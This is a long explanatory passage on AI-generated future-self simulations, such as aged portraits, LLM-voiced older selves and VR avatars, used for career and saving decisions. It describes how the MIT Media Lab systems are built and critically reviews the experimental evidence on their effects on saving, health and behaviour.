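# AI-generated simulations, avatars and future-self tools as aids to imagining outcomes

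## What are these tools, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A simulated future is a computer-generated picture, video, story, conversation or virtual environment that represents a possible outcome. Psychologists and designers make simulated futures for people who must choose between outcomes they have never experienced and cannot easily imagine. Much of the research concerns the simulated future self, which represents the user at an older age as an image, an avatar (a computer-drawn face or body) or a conversation partner. Some papers call it a "digital twin".

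A 24-year-old woman might be unable to decide whether to become a doctor or an engineer, the example careers in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The simplest tool would use what researchers call age progression, adding wrinkles and white hair to her photograph until she looked about 54. The portrait may make old age feel closer, but it contains no information about either career.

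A conversation would give her more detail. In the system that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, she would answer questions about the work, family, money and way of life she hopes for in thirty years. A large language model (a program trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text) would turn her answers into first-person memories of a life in medicine. She would then talk with an animated portrait of her older self, shown in a lab coat with a clinic in the background. The portrait would speak in a copy of her voice, and she could ask it about regrets. Another portrait, with its own memories, would represent a life in engineering. One version also proposes a career that the user never mentioned, such as bioengineering professor for someone who had written that she loves teaching.

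A generated story could reach her as a letter. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, asked young South Koreans who were exploring careers to write to their future selves, and for some of them a language model wrote the reply. A virtual environment, finally, would put her in a room with her older self. Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues (2024), in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, gave students a virtual reality headset and sat them opposite an empty chair. The student asked a question, switched chairs, and answered it from inside a body with his own face, ten years older. (The software could draw only male bodies, so the woman of the example would have needed a different program.)

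The tools differ in whether the user or a language model makes up what the older self says. In the virtual room, the software supplies the chairs and the face, and the user makes up the words, so anything she hears about a doctor's life is something she already believed. In the letter and the conversation, the model generates the words from her questionnaire and from what its training text contained about doctors. Neither method has any information about how her life would actually go.

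### Why finding out what people want takes imagination

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out which outcomes a person prefers, and how strongly. It can be a simple question or a choice experiment, which is a survey where people choose repeatedly between described options so that researchers can estimate how much they value each feature. In every case, the person has to imagine what the described outcomes would be like before answering.

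Part of that picture concerns her own feelings. Affective forecasting means predicting how an outcome will make one feel. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, count such forecasts "among the guiding stars by which people chart their life courses". Another part concerns states of affairs, which are ways things could be, whether or not anyone perceives them. The woman may want her patients to recover even after they have left her clinic and she has lost track of them, a preference that even a perfect forecast of her mood at 54 would leave out.

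Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer a simple model of how imagination affects the value people place on future outcomes. In the standard economic account, a benefit of size u that arrives after t years is worth u × e^(−rt) today, where r is the person's discount rate, a measure of how much she prefers the present. At a rate of 10% a year, a dollar ten years away is worth about 37 cents today. The rate is a matter of taste, so a choice can be correct only relative to the preferences of the person making it. The standard account also assumes that she already knows every u. Newall and Peacey instead assume that people have to simulate the future mentally, working forward from the present, and that they stop at some horizon S and leave out anything beyond it when they value their options.

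Suppose that medicine would give her ten hard years and then thirty good ones that make up for them, while engineering would be modestly rewarding from the fourth year on. If she imagines the next five years, she will see only medicine's hard years and say she prefers engineering, but if she imagines the next forty, she may well say the opposite. A survey would record two different preferences, even though her tastes, including her discount rate, are the same in both cases.

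This is probably the best theoretical case for the tools, since a simulated self of 54 lets the user look three decades further ahead. Newall and Peacey predict that looking further ahead lets people act more in line with their true preferences, though they offer this as a theory for others to test. Looking further ahead helps only if the imagined years resemble the real ones, and psychologists have a good deal of evidence that they often do not.

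### How imagination goes wrong

People are fairly good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but much worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error psychologists call the impact bias. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of college students who predicted how happy they would be a year after a lottery assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. The students expected a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes other studies that found the bias among voters, professors, sports fans and medical patients.

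One cause is focalism, the habit of thinking about one event and forgetting what else will be going on. When football fans predict how they will feel after a big win, they think about the game and forget the deadline at work or the car that needs fixing. Fans made more moderate predictions when researchers had them think carefully about such other events first.

Another cause is immune neglect, the failure to foresee one's own coping. People explain away their disappointments, mostly without noticing, so they leave this out of their forecasts. In an experiment described by Wilson and Gilbert, participants failed to get a desirable job. Ten minutes later, they were less upset if a single capricious interviewer had turned them down than if a whole team had, presumably because one person's verdict is easier to dismiss. They had not predicted this difference. Immune neglect distorts only forecasts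 of bad events, since people do not defend themselves against good ones.

Projection bias is the assumption that one's present state will persist. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Poonsiriwong and colleagues list projection bias among the causes of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate future feelings. This is slightly too simple, because projection bias can also make people underestimate a future feeling, as the shoppers do.

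These findings have critics. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* mentions methodological problems raised by recent studies, and *Using emotion to guide decisions* cites a meta-analysis and experiments by Levine and colleagues in which people predicted the intensity of their feelings about an event more accurately than they predicted how they would feel in general. The dormitory students had to predict their overall happiness, which is the harder task. So the woman may predict fairly well how much failing an anatomy exam would hurt, but still be badly wrong about how happy she would be as a doctor.

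A more vivid picture won't necessarily correct these errors. The exercise that moderated the football fans' forecasts drew their attention away from the game. A portrait of someone in a lab coat in front of a clinic draws attention to the job, so it would probably make focalism worse, if anything. The tools seem more likely to help with immune neglect, because a simulated older self can describe how a failed exam stopped mattering, which forecasters tend to leave out. Wilson and Gilbert thought it was worth making forecasts more accurate but suspected it would be difficult, because it is hard to imagine having already made sense of something that still seems extraordinary.

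Gilbert and colleagues also describe a simpler error, which they call misconstrual, in which people imagine a different event from the one that happens. "Being a doctor" could mean working in a rural practice or working a night shift in an emergency ward, but a simulation has to depict one specific version.

### Measuring the tie to an older self

Researchers who test simulated future selves most often measure future self-continuity, meaning how connected and similar to their future self people feel, and how vividly and positively they see it. They seldom check whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate, which would take years. The focus on continuity is based on the idea that people make sacrifices for those they feel close to, and that many treat their older self rather like a stranger. McMichael and Kwan (2025), in *A Review of Temporal Self-Perceptions Among Emerging Adults*, report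 that similarity, vividness and positivity each add to our understanding of how people see their future selves.

Researchers measure these qualities with questionnaires. For similarity and connection, Ganschow and colleagues showed participants seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap and asked which pair best represented their present self and themselves in ten years. For vividness, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I find it easy to imagine myself 10 years from now". For positivity, they rated how much they liked that future person. The similarity and connection ratings agreed so poorly in this sample that Ganschow and colleagues analysed them separately, although researchers had expected similarity and connection to be the same thing.

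Episodic future thinking is the act of imagining a specific event in one's own future in detail, such as the first morning on a ward. It is an activity rather than a feeling like continuity, and researchers measure it less uniformly. Some test how far ahead people think by having them continue a story about a man who wakes up and considers his future. Newall and Peacey cite a study in which the stories told by heroin addicts covered an average of nine days, while those told by comparable people without an addiction covered 4.7 years. Other researchers test how vividly people can picture things in general. Ganschow and colleagues had participants picture sixteen scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate each image on a scale from no image at all to as clear as real seeing.

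None of these scales measures whether the imagined future is accurate. The woman could find it easy to picture herself at 54, like what she saw and feel close to that future self, even if the career she pictured hardly exists.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Researchers use simulated future selves to change behaviour, improve mood and help people find out what they prefer. Papers in the field tend to list successes in all three together. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, for instance, introduce a tool for choosing between careers by citing earlier work on retirement saving, grades, delinquency and anxiety.

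When the aim is to change behaviour, the researcher has a desired outcome in advance, such as people saving more or drinking less. A tool that made everybody save more would count as a complete success, even though some of them might have had good reason to spend the money now, for example on a sick parent. Newall and Peacey, by contrast, treat a preference for the present as an error only where the person later regrets the choice, and accept that someone may consistently want things sooner.

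A tool meant to improve mood can do so with content that has little bearing on the user's decision. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes a design concept for a chatbot that speaks as the user from a hopeful near future. A user worries about moving abroad to study and hating it. The chatbot replies that the first weeks were strange, that it found a favourite coffee spot, and that moving back is always possible. This reply is kind and may well calm the user, but it would do so whether or not the move was a good idea. Gilbert and colleagues had already pointed out that forecasts comfort people in the present, and that people may distort their forecasts to get that comfort.

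A tool can also achieve one of the first two aims without the other. Ganschow and colleagues expected a rosy view of the future self to have no effect on action, or even to reduce it, since pleasant fantasies can suggest that success will come without effort.

It is harder to measure whether a tool has helped someone find out what she prefers, because there is no known correct answer to compare with hers. The closest to a standard measure is the decisional conflict questionnaire, which measures how uncertain, uninformed or unclear about their values people feel when making a choice. But a person may get the same score whether she feels certain because she understands her options or because a friendly simulation of her older self told her that everything worked out. More saving and less anxiety are therefore weak evidence that a tool has helped people know what they want.

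### From aged avatars to conversations

Modern work on these tools began in 2011, when the psychologist Hal Hershfield and colleagues published experiments in which people met aged avatars of themselves in virtual reality. Other researchers then took the idea out of the laboratory, showing aged portraits to bank customers, having convicted offenders talk with older versions of themselves in virtual reality, and building a smartphone app that aged a selfie by about ten years and turned it into an avatar. Other exercises from the same period needed only paper, with people writing to their future selves and sometimes replying as them.

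Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to bring the two lines together in *Future You*, which combined an aged portrait with a text chat so that users under 30 could exchange messages with a simulated version of themselves at 60. By the end of 2025, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had compared text, voice and a talking avatar in another paper titled *Future You*, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues had moved from a single future self to several representing alternative choices. Hershfield is a co-author of all three papers.

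Many people have begun to ask ordinary chatbots for help with such decisions. An article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Rozmowa z przyszłym „ja" zmienia decyzje. Tak działa nowy eksperyment z AI*, cites a survey in which one in three American adults had used a chatbot for help with a career decision.

### Information or vividness, aid or steering

Suppose the woman leaned towards engineering, but after talking with her simulated older selves she wants to be a doctor. She may have learned something, for instance that she had never thought past the years of training. Or the simulated doctor may have been more vivid than the engineer. Vividness is how concrete, sensory and emotionally engaging a presentation is, apart from the facts it contains. A sentence about night shifts and a film of her own tired face in a hospital corridor could convey the same fact, but she might choose differently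 after each. It is not obvious which choice to trust, because the film could have exaggerated the fact or made her grasp it for the first time. Anne Wilson, a social psychologist quoted in Rzeczpospolita, worries that AI tools can look believable while offering little that is concrete or useful.

Someone also has to decide what the older selves are like. Gupta (2026), in *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, a column for the magazine Science News, describes this as the problem of what information to feed the bots. Whoever chooses that information also decides, to some extent, what the user will find attractive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues made the defensible choice to have their program write a good outcome for every option, but another developer could give the doctor a warm family and the engineer a divorce. The user would have trouble noticing, because she came to the tool without a picture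 of her own to compare it with.

Such influence becomes manipulation when it bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it instead of giving them reasons. Albrecht and colleagues name manipulation and overreliance as risks of very realistic or emotionally responsive avatars. Forecasting errors are weaknesses of this kind, and a developer who knows about focalism can use it to promote a particular career as easily as correct for it.

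## How is a simulated future built?

The simulated future selves made at the MIT Media Lab combine what the user writes, what a language model adds from patterns in its training text, and the designers' instructions about what kind of story the model should write. Once the avatar starts talking, the user can't easily tell these apart. They are easier to separate by following the system of Poonsiriwong and colleagues from the first question to the conversation, with the 24-year-old who can't choose between medicine and engineering as the user.

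### What the user supplies

The system first asks her for an important decision that she faces in the next year and is unsure about. She has to state it as a choice between two options, A and B, and say which way she is leaning. This simplifies the decision, since someone considering five careers would have to drop three before starting. Some of the real participants' choices were less tidy than hers. One was choosing between medical school and full-time currency trading, and another between law school and starting a family.

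She then fills in a questionnaire about her life in thirty years, which gives a sample answer to each question for people who don't know what to write. The questions Poonsiriwong and colleagues list are all about what she wants. A forecaster would also ask about her exam results, her health and how much debt she could carry.

The MIT Media Lab recommends that users of the public version of its text-based tool answer the survey in as much detail as possible. More detail will make the simulated older self easier to recognise, but it won't make the users' hopes more likely to come true.

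### The face and the voice

A user can upload a photograph of herself and ask Nano Banana, an image-editing model from Google, to make her look thirty years older. The model has learned from other people's photographs how faces tend to change with age, so it can produce a typical older version of her face, but it can't predict whether she will smoke or fall ill.

The system uses the same aged portrait for every option, so the user's face looks the same after thirty years of night shifts on a ward as after thirty years at an engineer's desk. To distinguish the doctor visually, the system adds a lab coat and a clinic to suit the decision.

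Another program, LivePortrait, turns the still picture into two video clips, one of the older woman listening and one of her talking. The system plays the first by default and switches to the second when the avatar answers. She reads a standard paragraph aloud, and software from ElevenLabs copies her current voice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe no step that ages it. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More* likens the result to a Zoom call.

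### Writing the memories

The system then sends her decision and answers to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes the older self's memories for each option.

The designers require the older self to recount these memories in phrases that link the two ages, such as "I remember wondering if I had made the right choice at your age". She also has to cover achievements and money, everyday feelings and relationships, and the meaning of her life. The designers' examples include publishing fifteen papers and getting tenure, drinking morning coffee on the porch with a partner, and feeling that she has given her students something lasting.

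Suppose our user wrote only that she would like to teach and live comfortably. The model would then have supplied the number of papers and the porch. A language model learns which words tend to follow which others, so when it describes a contented professor in her fifties, it produces the kind of details found in stories about such people. These details make the life easy to picture, but they are the part least connected to her.

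The model can also respond differently to different users. Gupta describes preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and look for stability. That research was about advice, but a model with this tendency might well write a bolder future for a user from a richer family.

The avatar opens the conversation with a scripted greeting and asks what she would like to know. The model composes the avatar's answers from the memories and has to invent one if she asks about something they don't cover. If she stays silent for twenty seconds, the avatar tells her that big decisions can be overwhelming and that it is there for her. Conversations lasted at least seven minutes.

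UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers deliberately kept the simulated selves from offering suggestions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes the single-avatar versions as "advocating only for" one option and mentions that participants asked their avatars for advice. An older self who describes how well medicine turned out is recommending it, even if she never says "you should".

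### How a hope becomes a fact

This process is easier to see in the first version of the tool, the 2024 *Future You*, because its designers published the whole prompt, the instructions given to the model. Users chatted by text with a single simulated self aged 60, and an image model called StyleCLIP aged their portraits to match. The chat ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

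The prompt is a template that the program filled in from the questionnaire. It introduces an interview with the user, "who is a successful [whatever the user hoped to become]". It gives the model the user's real past, including a low point, a turning point and something to be proud of. It then sets the user's age at 60 and presents the place and daily routine they wished for as facts about their present life. The older self can also "give definitive advice", which is odd because the program has just made up its life.

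GPT-3.5 then answered further questions on each topic, and the program joined the answers into one backstory. In the paper's example, a user wants to teach high school biology in Boston, and the model adds two details the user hadn't mentioned: a struggling student who finally passed the class, and a field trip to a nature preserve where everybody was excited.

Before the user could type anything, the program made the older self introduce itself and mention casually that the future might turn out differently. The older self then told its "happiest stories" about the family.

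A reporter who tried this version for Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself* received ten paragraph-long messages that mostly repackaged his own answers. His simulated older self said things had turned out "pretty great". When he asked about regrets, it said that he had neglected his mother to finish his first book and that she had died before it came out. The designers had asked for a success story, but a story about regret usually needs a loss, and the model supplied one. According to the article, the model was trained on his answers, but in the paper's design the answers only go into the prompt. This is why the program can produce a life story within moments, and why the story contains so little that he hadn't supplied.

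Albrecht and colleagues kept this way of writing memories in 2025 but replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude 4.

### Why every path turns out well

Poonsiriwong and colleagues instruct the model to show how each choice could lead to a good outcome. Their stated aim is to help users see the "best realistic version" of each path without presuming to know which is better. Gupta gives another reason: imagining negative futures can increase mental distress.

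The second reason is sensible, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test it. An image of oneself at 54, divorced and full of regret, speaking in one's own voice, could be upsetting, and it might add to the usual overestimate of how long a setback will hurt. The researchers list distress at negative outcomes among the effects they did not examine, along with unrealistic expectations, which are the more obvious danger of showing only good outcomes.

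Giving every option a happy ending works badly when one option is much riskier than the other, though it may be fair between two similar careers. Take the participant who was choosing between medical school and currency trading. Suppose success as a trader would be worth 10 to him, success as a doctor 8, and failure at either 1, and that one trader in ten succeeds, against nine medical students in ten. On average, trading is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and medicine 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A tool that shows him only the successful trader and the successful doctor makes trading look better, 10 to 8, because it leaves out the odds of success, which ought to decide the matter.

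The instruction also rules out what may be the best use of a simulated older self, which is to remind people that they will cope with disappointments, because the story would have to include some. The philosopher Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot that, according to Gupta, leads people through hours of exercises, including one that considers how each option might turn out well or badly. That design seems better for a decision with real risks, although few people who would chat to an avatar for seven minutes will complete hours of exercises.

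### The option that the user never mentioned

Some users meet a third older self because the designers decided that there should be a third option. The model identifies the category that the user's two options belong to, such as careers, and selects another option in that category that suits her questionnaire answers. It generated the bioengineering professor this way, selecting the profession itself but taking the love of teaching from the user.

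A good career adviser might well make the same suggestion. However, the method is limited because it searches within the category the user started from. A woman who asks about two professions will tend to get a third, when she might need a year off. It is also unclear what category covers both law school and starting a family. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used only one way of prompting for the third option and think better ones are possible.

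A fifth of the people who met this third self said afterwards that they would choose its path. The decision scientist Simon van Baal, quoted by Gupta, points out that the new option may have matched a deeper desire or may have led people to a bad choice, and that companies can already sell people worse products because they are new. The way the system presents the option adds to this worry. Someone choosing between medicine and engineering has probably spent months thinking about what is wrong with each, but the system shows them a happy life in bioengineering before they have had time to find its drawbacks.

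### From portraits to places

*Possible You*, by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, describes a career tool that shows users pictures of themselves in future jobs. The program takes the face from the user's photograph and uses DALL-E, an OpenAI image model, to generate a new picture with that face in a hospital, a studio or a laboratory. Each user gets six future selves. Three have careers that the user named, and the program infers the other three from the conversation. In the printed example, an 18-year-old who wants to be an astronaut, a video game designer or a travel writer also meets a chef, an urban planner and a science educator.

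*Possible You* handles two of the earlier problems better. If a user gives a vague answer, such as enjoying helping others, the chatbot asks for a specific moment when this felt meaningful, so that more of the final story comes from the user. The stories also draw on data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and must mention difficulties, but the astronaut's story shows that these requirements may achieve little. Its hero studies aerospace engineering, joins a space agency, is selected, and overcomes weightlessness and isolation with the help of training, crewmates and resilience. The printed story contains no figure for how many applicants space agencies reject, which an 18-year-old considering the job should surely know first.

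More advanced scene generators would have to invent even more detail. An edited photograph shows one moment from one angle. A video model, which produces a moving clip from a description or a still picture, also has to generate what happens next. An interactive world model generates a place the user can move through, producing each new view in response to her movements. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, could keep such a place consistent for a few minutes. If our user turned a corner in a generated hospital, the model would have to generate the next corridor, which might be calm or full of patients on trolleys. Her questionnaire doesn't cover corridors, so this detail would come from the model's training data or from an instruction, and it could easily affect how she felt about medicine.

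### What would accuracy mean?

A simulated future could be accurate in several ways. It could be faithful to what the user wrote, which she can check. It could be possible, meaning that some people do live like that. A stricter standard is that the simulations, taken together, match how often outcomes occur among real people. If thirty in a hundred doctors like her leave medicine within ten years, about thirty in a hundred simulated doctors should have left by then. A simulation could also predict what will happen to her in particular.

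The MIT system is designed to meet the first two standards. It cannot meet the third because it is instructed to make each path turn out well, so a simulated doctor who regrets becoming one will almost never appear. Poonsiriwong and colleagues disclaim the fourth, describing the avatars as "simulations, not prophecies".

Researchers measure how accurate or realistic the result seems. In *Possible You*, people who found their simulated futures more realistic also felt more connected to their future selves, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that the connection may have come first. Albrecht and colleagues compared language models by having each one talk to five simulated participants, based on real people's profiles, and having GPT-4 grade the conversations. Claude 4 scored 6.15 on average and GPT-3.5 scored 4.37, which they report as a 40.8% improvement in user experience, though no human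 users took part. The grades covered qualities such as trust, persuasion and human likeness, and a model could score well on all of them while describing a life that almost nobody leads.

There is better evidence that language models can imitate people as they are now. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people's answers can change. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own. If someone gave the same answer both times to 80 of 100 questions, the model would match about 68 of their answers.

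*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) later reported less encouraging results from comparing people with their simulated counterparts on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. The correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. So even when simulating people in the present, accuracy depends a good deal on the question.

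Neither result would support a forecast thirty years ahead, however good the imitation became. A long interview contains many clues to a person's current opinions, but whether our user will be content at 54 depends on whom she meets, what happens to her health and what doctors' work involves by then. An interview today couldn't reveal any of these.

The user will also change, and people tend to underestimate how much, which is known as the end-of-history illusion. The 2024 *Future You* reports that users found their older selves' lives different from their own but the values and beliefs consistent, and suggests that the tool may therefore help against the illusion. That seems doubtful. The values are consistent because the program copied them from a questionnaire the user had just filled in, and an older self who still believes everything the user believes now is more likely to strengthen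 the illusion.

None of the MIT studies compares a simulated life with one that somebody lived. Their own participants can't provide that comparison yet, because someone who met a self thirty years older in 2025 won't reach that age until 2055. Even then, she will have lived at most one of the lives she was shown. If she became a doctor, nobody could check what her simulated engineer self had told her, or how the two lives would have differed, which is what she needed to know.

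Researchers could get a partial answer sooner by finding life-story questionnaires that people filled in decades ago, having a model write those people's futures, and comparing these with what happened to groups who made different choices. But this test would overstate how well the model can predict the future of someone who is 24 now. A model trained on recent text has a lot of information about the decades that followed for someone who was 24 in 1995, including the growth of the internet, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

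## Do pictures and avatars of an older self change what people do?

Researchers can test whether seeing a simulated older self changes what people do now, though they can't yet check whether the simulation describes the future correctly. Most experiments have used a silent picture or avatar, and many have measured saving. The effects seem largest when people divide up imaginary money soon after seeing the face, and they shrink or disappear when researchers look at bank accounts, shopping and grades.

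### Imaginary money in the laboratory

This line of work began with four small studies reported in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011). In the first, 50 people with an average age of 20 put on a virtual reality headset and looked into a virtual mirror. Half saw an avatar with their present face, and half saw one with their face digitally aged to about 70. They looked at it for about a minute and answered a few personal questions, such as what their passion in life was. After taking off the headset, they imagined receiving an unexpected $1,000 and divided it among a present for someone special, a retirement fund, an extravagant occasion and a checking account.

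Participants who had seen the aged face put an average of $172 into the retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others. The gap is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), conventionally a medium effect. The statistical evidence is weaker than the doubling suggests. Hershfield and colleagues report a p-value of 0.035 from a one-tailed test, which is the probability of the aged-face group saving more by at least this much if the face made no difference. The more usual two-tailed test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, and would give about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

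Someone who has just met her 70-year-old self and then sees "retirement fund" on a list may also guess what the experimenter hopes for. To address this, the next study showed all 21 participants an aged face, either their own or that of another participant of the same sex and race. The researchers then pretended that the session had finished early and offered the participants an apparently unrelated survey to earn the rest of their pay.

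The survey contained three money tasks. In the one with real payments, people chose 21 times between a smaller sum now and a larger one 10 to 75 days later, and the researchers paid them a third of the amount they chose in one randomly picked answer. Across the three tasks, people who had seen their own aged face were more patient (p = 0.056). The disguise was good, but 21 people are too few to establish whether seeing an aged face makes people more patient.

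The last two studies used a web page instead of a headset. In one, 42 students moved a slider to choose how much of their salary to save for retirement, from 0% to 10%, and the page showed how each choice would affect their income now and in retirement. Next to the slider, half saw their present face, which smiled as they kept more money to spend and frowned as they saved more. The others saw a face aged to about 65 that did the opposite. The students with the aged face chose to save 6.76% and the others 5.20% (d = 0.77), after the researchers excluded two outliers, both from the aged-face group. At the salary of $64,000 that the software assumed for age 40, the difference would be about $1,000 a year.

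These students may simply have moved the slider towards the smile. The other slider study therefore showed 40 American adults faces that stayed neutral, and the gap remained, at 6.17% against 4.41% (d = 0.74). This is probably the best evidence of the four that the age of the face matters. However, neither slider study had a group that saw no face. Seeing their present selves might remind people of things they want to buy this month, so part of the gap could come from the comparison group saving less than usual.

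Small samples are the main weakness, as the summary *increasing saving with future self computer aged photos* from Britain's Money and Pensions Service (MaPS) points out. With 25 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant on the usual two-tailed test. If the true effect is smaller, it will look too large whenever the result is significant. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size should produce a significant result about half the time at best, so four in a row would all do so about one time in sixteen. Perhaps the researchers were lucky, or the true effect is larger. Unsuccessful attempts may also have gone unpublished, which is common in psychology, though nothing in the paper shows that this happened here. Hershfield and colleagues call the results preliminary.

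Newall and Peacey cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) on episodic future thinking, or imagining future events. By their account, it suggests that the technique improves health choices, such as those about overeating, about as much as it improves choices between sums of money. But people can imagine a future event without seeing an aged portrait, so this estimate doesn't measure the portrait's effect.

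### What happened in real accounts

Daniel Goldstein, one of the 2011 researchers, suggested that employers put an aged version of each worker's ID photo on the benefits section of the company website, according to the Russell Sage Foundation, which helped to fund the studies. His team had argued that a brief effect could be enough, because people rarely revisit their pension contribution after choosing it.

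Goldstein and Hershfield later tested the idea with real savers in Mexico. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with all 48,853 clients of one pension provider who used a government savings app. During August 2018, half of them received eight messages inviting them to see what they would look like in old age. At the same times, the other half received eight messages that simply encouraged them to save.

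Clients who followed the invitation could take a selfie, and software aged it by about 20 years. Below the picture was a question about how much they wanted to save so that the person in it would live well. About 45% of the invited clients opened the page, 28% took a selfie, and 10.5% went on to the savings app.

In the invited group, 1.7% made a one-time contribution to their pension, compared with 1.5% in the other group. Robalino and colleagues correctly describe this as a 16% increase (412 people instead of 355). A pension provider would get a better idea of what to expect from the absolute difference, which is roughly one extra contributor for every 430 people invited.

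Most of the invited clients never saw an aged face, which diluted any effect of the picture. If the picture accounted for all 57 extra contributors, it raised the contribution rate among people who took a selfie by about 0.8 percentage points. But an invitation from one's "future self" is more intriguing than a reminder to save, and it may have made people think about their pension whether or not they cared more about their older self. Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

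The result also looks weaker beside the two main yes-or-no outcomes that the researchers publicly registered before starting: whether clients enrolled in recurring deposits, and whether they made any voluntary contribution. The invitations had no significant effect on either. According to the supplement by Robalino and colleagues, 14.9% of the comparison group made some voluntary contribution that month, and the share in the invited group was about a tenth of a percentage point lower. (The paper's remark that over 98% of clients contributed nothing can therefore only refer to one-time contributions.) The researchers say they added the analysis of one-time contributions afterwards. That was sensible, but, as they also warn, testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance.

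Invited clients contributed 54% more in total, 1.68 million pesos against 1.09 million, but these totals match the supplement's figures for one-time contributions alone. With recurring deposits included, invited clients averaged about 221 pesos each against 187, an 18% difference that falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers prefer Tobit regression, a method for data in which most values are zero. It shows a significant rise in the size of one-time contributions, but not in voluntary contributions as a whole.

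Robalino and colleagues also estimate that extending the scheme to all 2.2 million users of the app would produce about 470 pesos of savings for every peso spent. This estimate applies an average increase of 24 pesos to every user. The standard error of that average is 18 pesos, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 11 pesos to a rise of 60. Emails are so cheap that the scheme might well pay for itself with a much smaller effect, but the estimate of 470 pesos is too uncertain to plan around.

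*Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* (2024) reports another field experiment, with 415 customers of an investment firm. One group saw no mention of a future self, a second read a text about their future self, and a third read the same text and saw a digitally aged picture of themselves. Making the connection with the future self more vivid increased people's intention to save for retirement, but the effect on how much they invested was modest and short-lived.

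### Drinking, walking and studying

If an aged face makes people care more about their future in general, it should change other behaviour too. In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues, 2022), 24 convicted men switched between a virtual body with their present face and one that looked ten years older. As his present self, each man said which habits, such as drug use or regular exercise, applied to him. As his older self, he sorted them into helpful and harmful and recorded advice, which he heard after switching back to his younger body.

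A week later, the 21 men who returned scored 2.8 on a questionnaire about behaviour such as drinking and overspending, down from 3.3 (d = 0.34). This drop was not significant, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.07), although the paper's title uses the word "reduces". The number who reported drinking fell from 11 to 6, and the number who had spent more than they intended fell from 15 to 11. Of the items the researchers checked, only these two changed significantly, so they are weaker evidence than if no other items had been checked.

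The experiment also had no randomly assigned comparison group. The researchers later measured 23 other offenders a week apart, without the virtual reality session, and found no significant change. But those men started with a score of only 2.26, lower than the first group's final score, and people who start with a high score often score closer to the average when measured again, even without any intervention. The men in the first group also reported their own behaviour soon after an exercise that had scored their habits, so some may have wanted to report a better week.

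In one unwelcome change, the men saw fewer opportunities ahead of them a week after the session than immediately after it. The researchers suggest that the exercise made the men realise how much their past choices had limited them, and that this may be a necessary step towards changing. It could also simply discourage them.

*The Effect of a Future-Self Avatar Mobile Health Intervention (FutureMe)* (Mönninghoff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) measured exercise and diet without relying on self-reports. A phone app counted steps and read the digital receipts from users' supermarket loyalty cards. In one version, a cartoon avatar 20 years older than the user became visibly healthier or less healthy depending on what the user bought and how much they walked. The comparison group used the same app with text and graphics instead of the avatar.

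After 12 weeks, the avatar had no significant effect on steps or on the quality of food purchases. The avatar group's typical daily step count rose by 242, but the starting figure came from 41 people and the final one from only 12, so the comparison is partly between different people. At the end, the comparison group was buying significantly healthier food than the avatar group (p = 0.02), although its purchases had looked somewhat healthier from the start. The avatar group did report more intrinsic motivation to live healthily.

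The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because most participants stopped using the app. The researchers calculated that they needed 74 to 88 people. They assigned 95, but only 30 finished. The dropout is also informative, because the avatar was supposed to make the app more engaging and people in both groups lost interest.

A larger trial provides clearer evidence about students. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self*, Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to three groups of 107. All the students set goals for the coming week, month and year. One group then used an app for three weeks that included an avatar of their face ten years older. Another had three half-hour sessions in virtual reality, where they asked their older self questions and answered them from the older self's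 virtual body. The comparison group received no further help.

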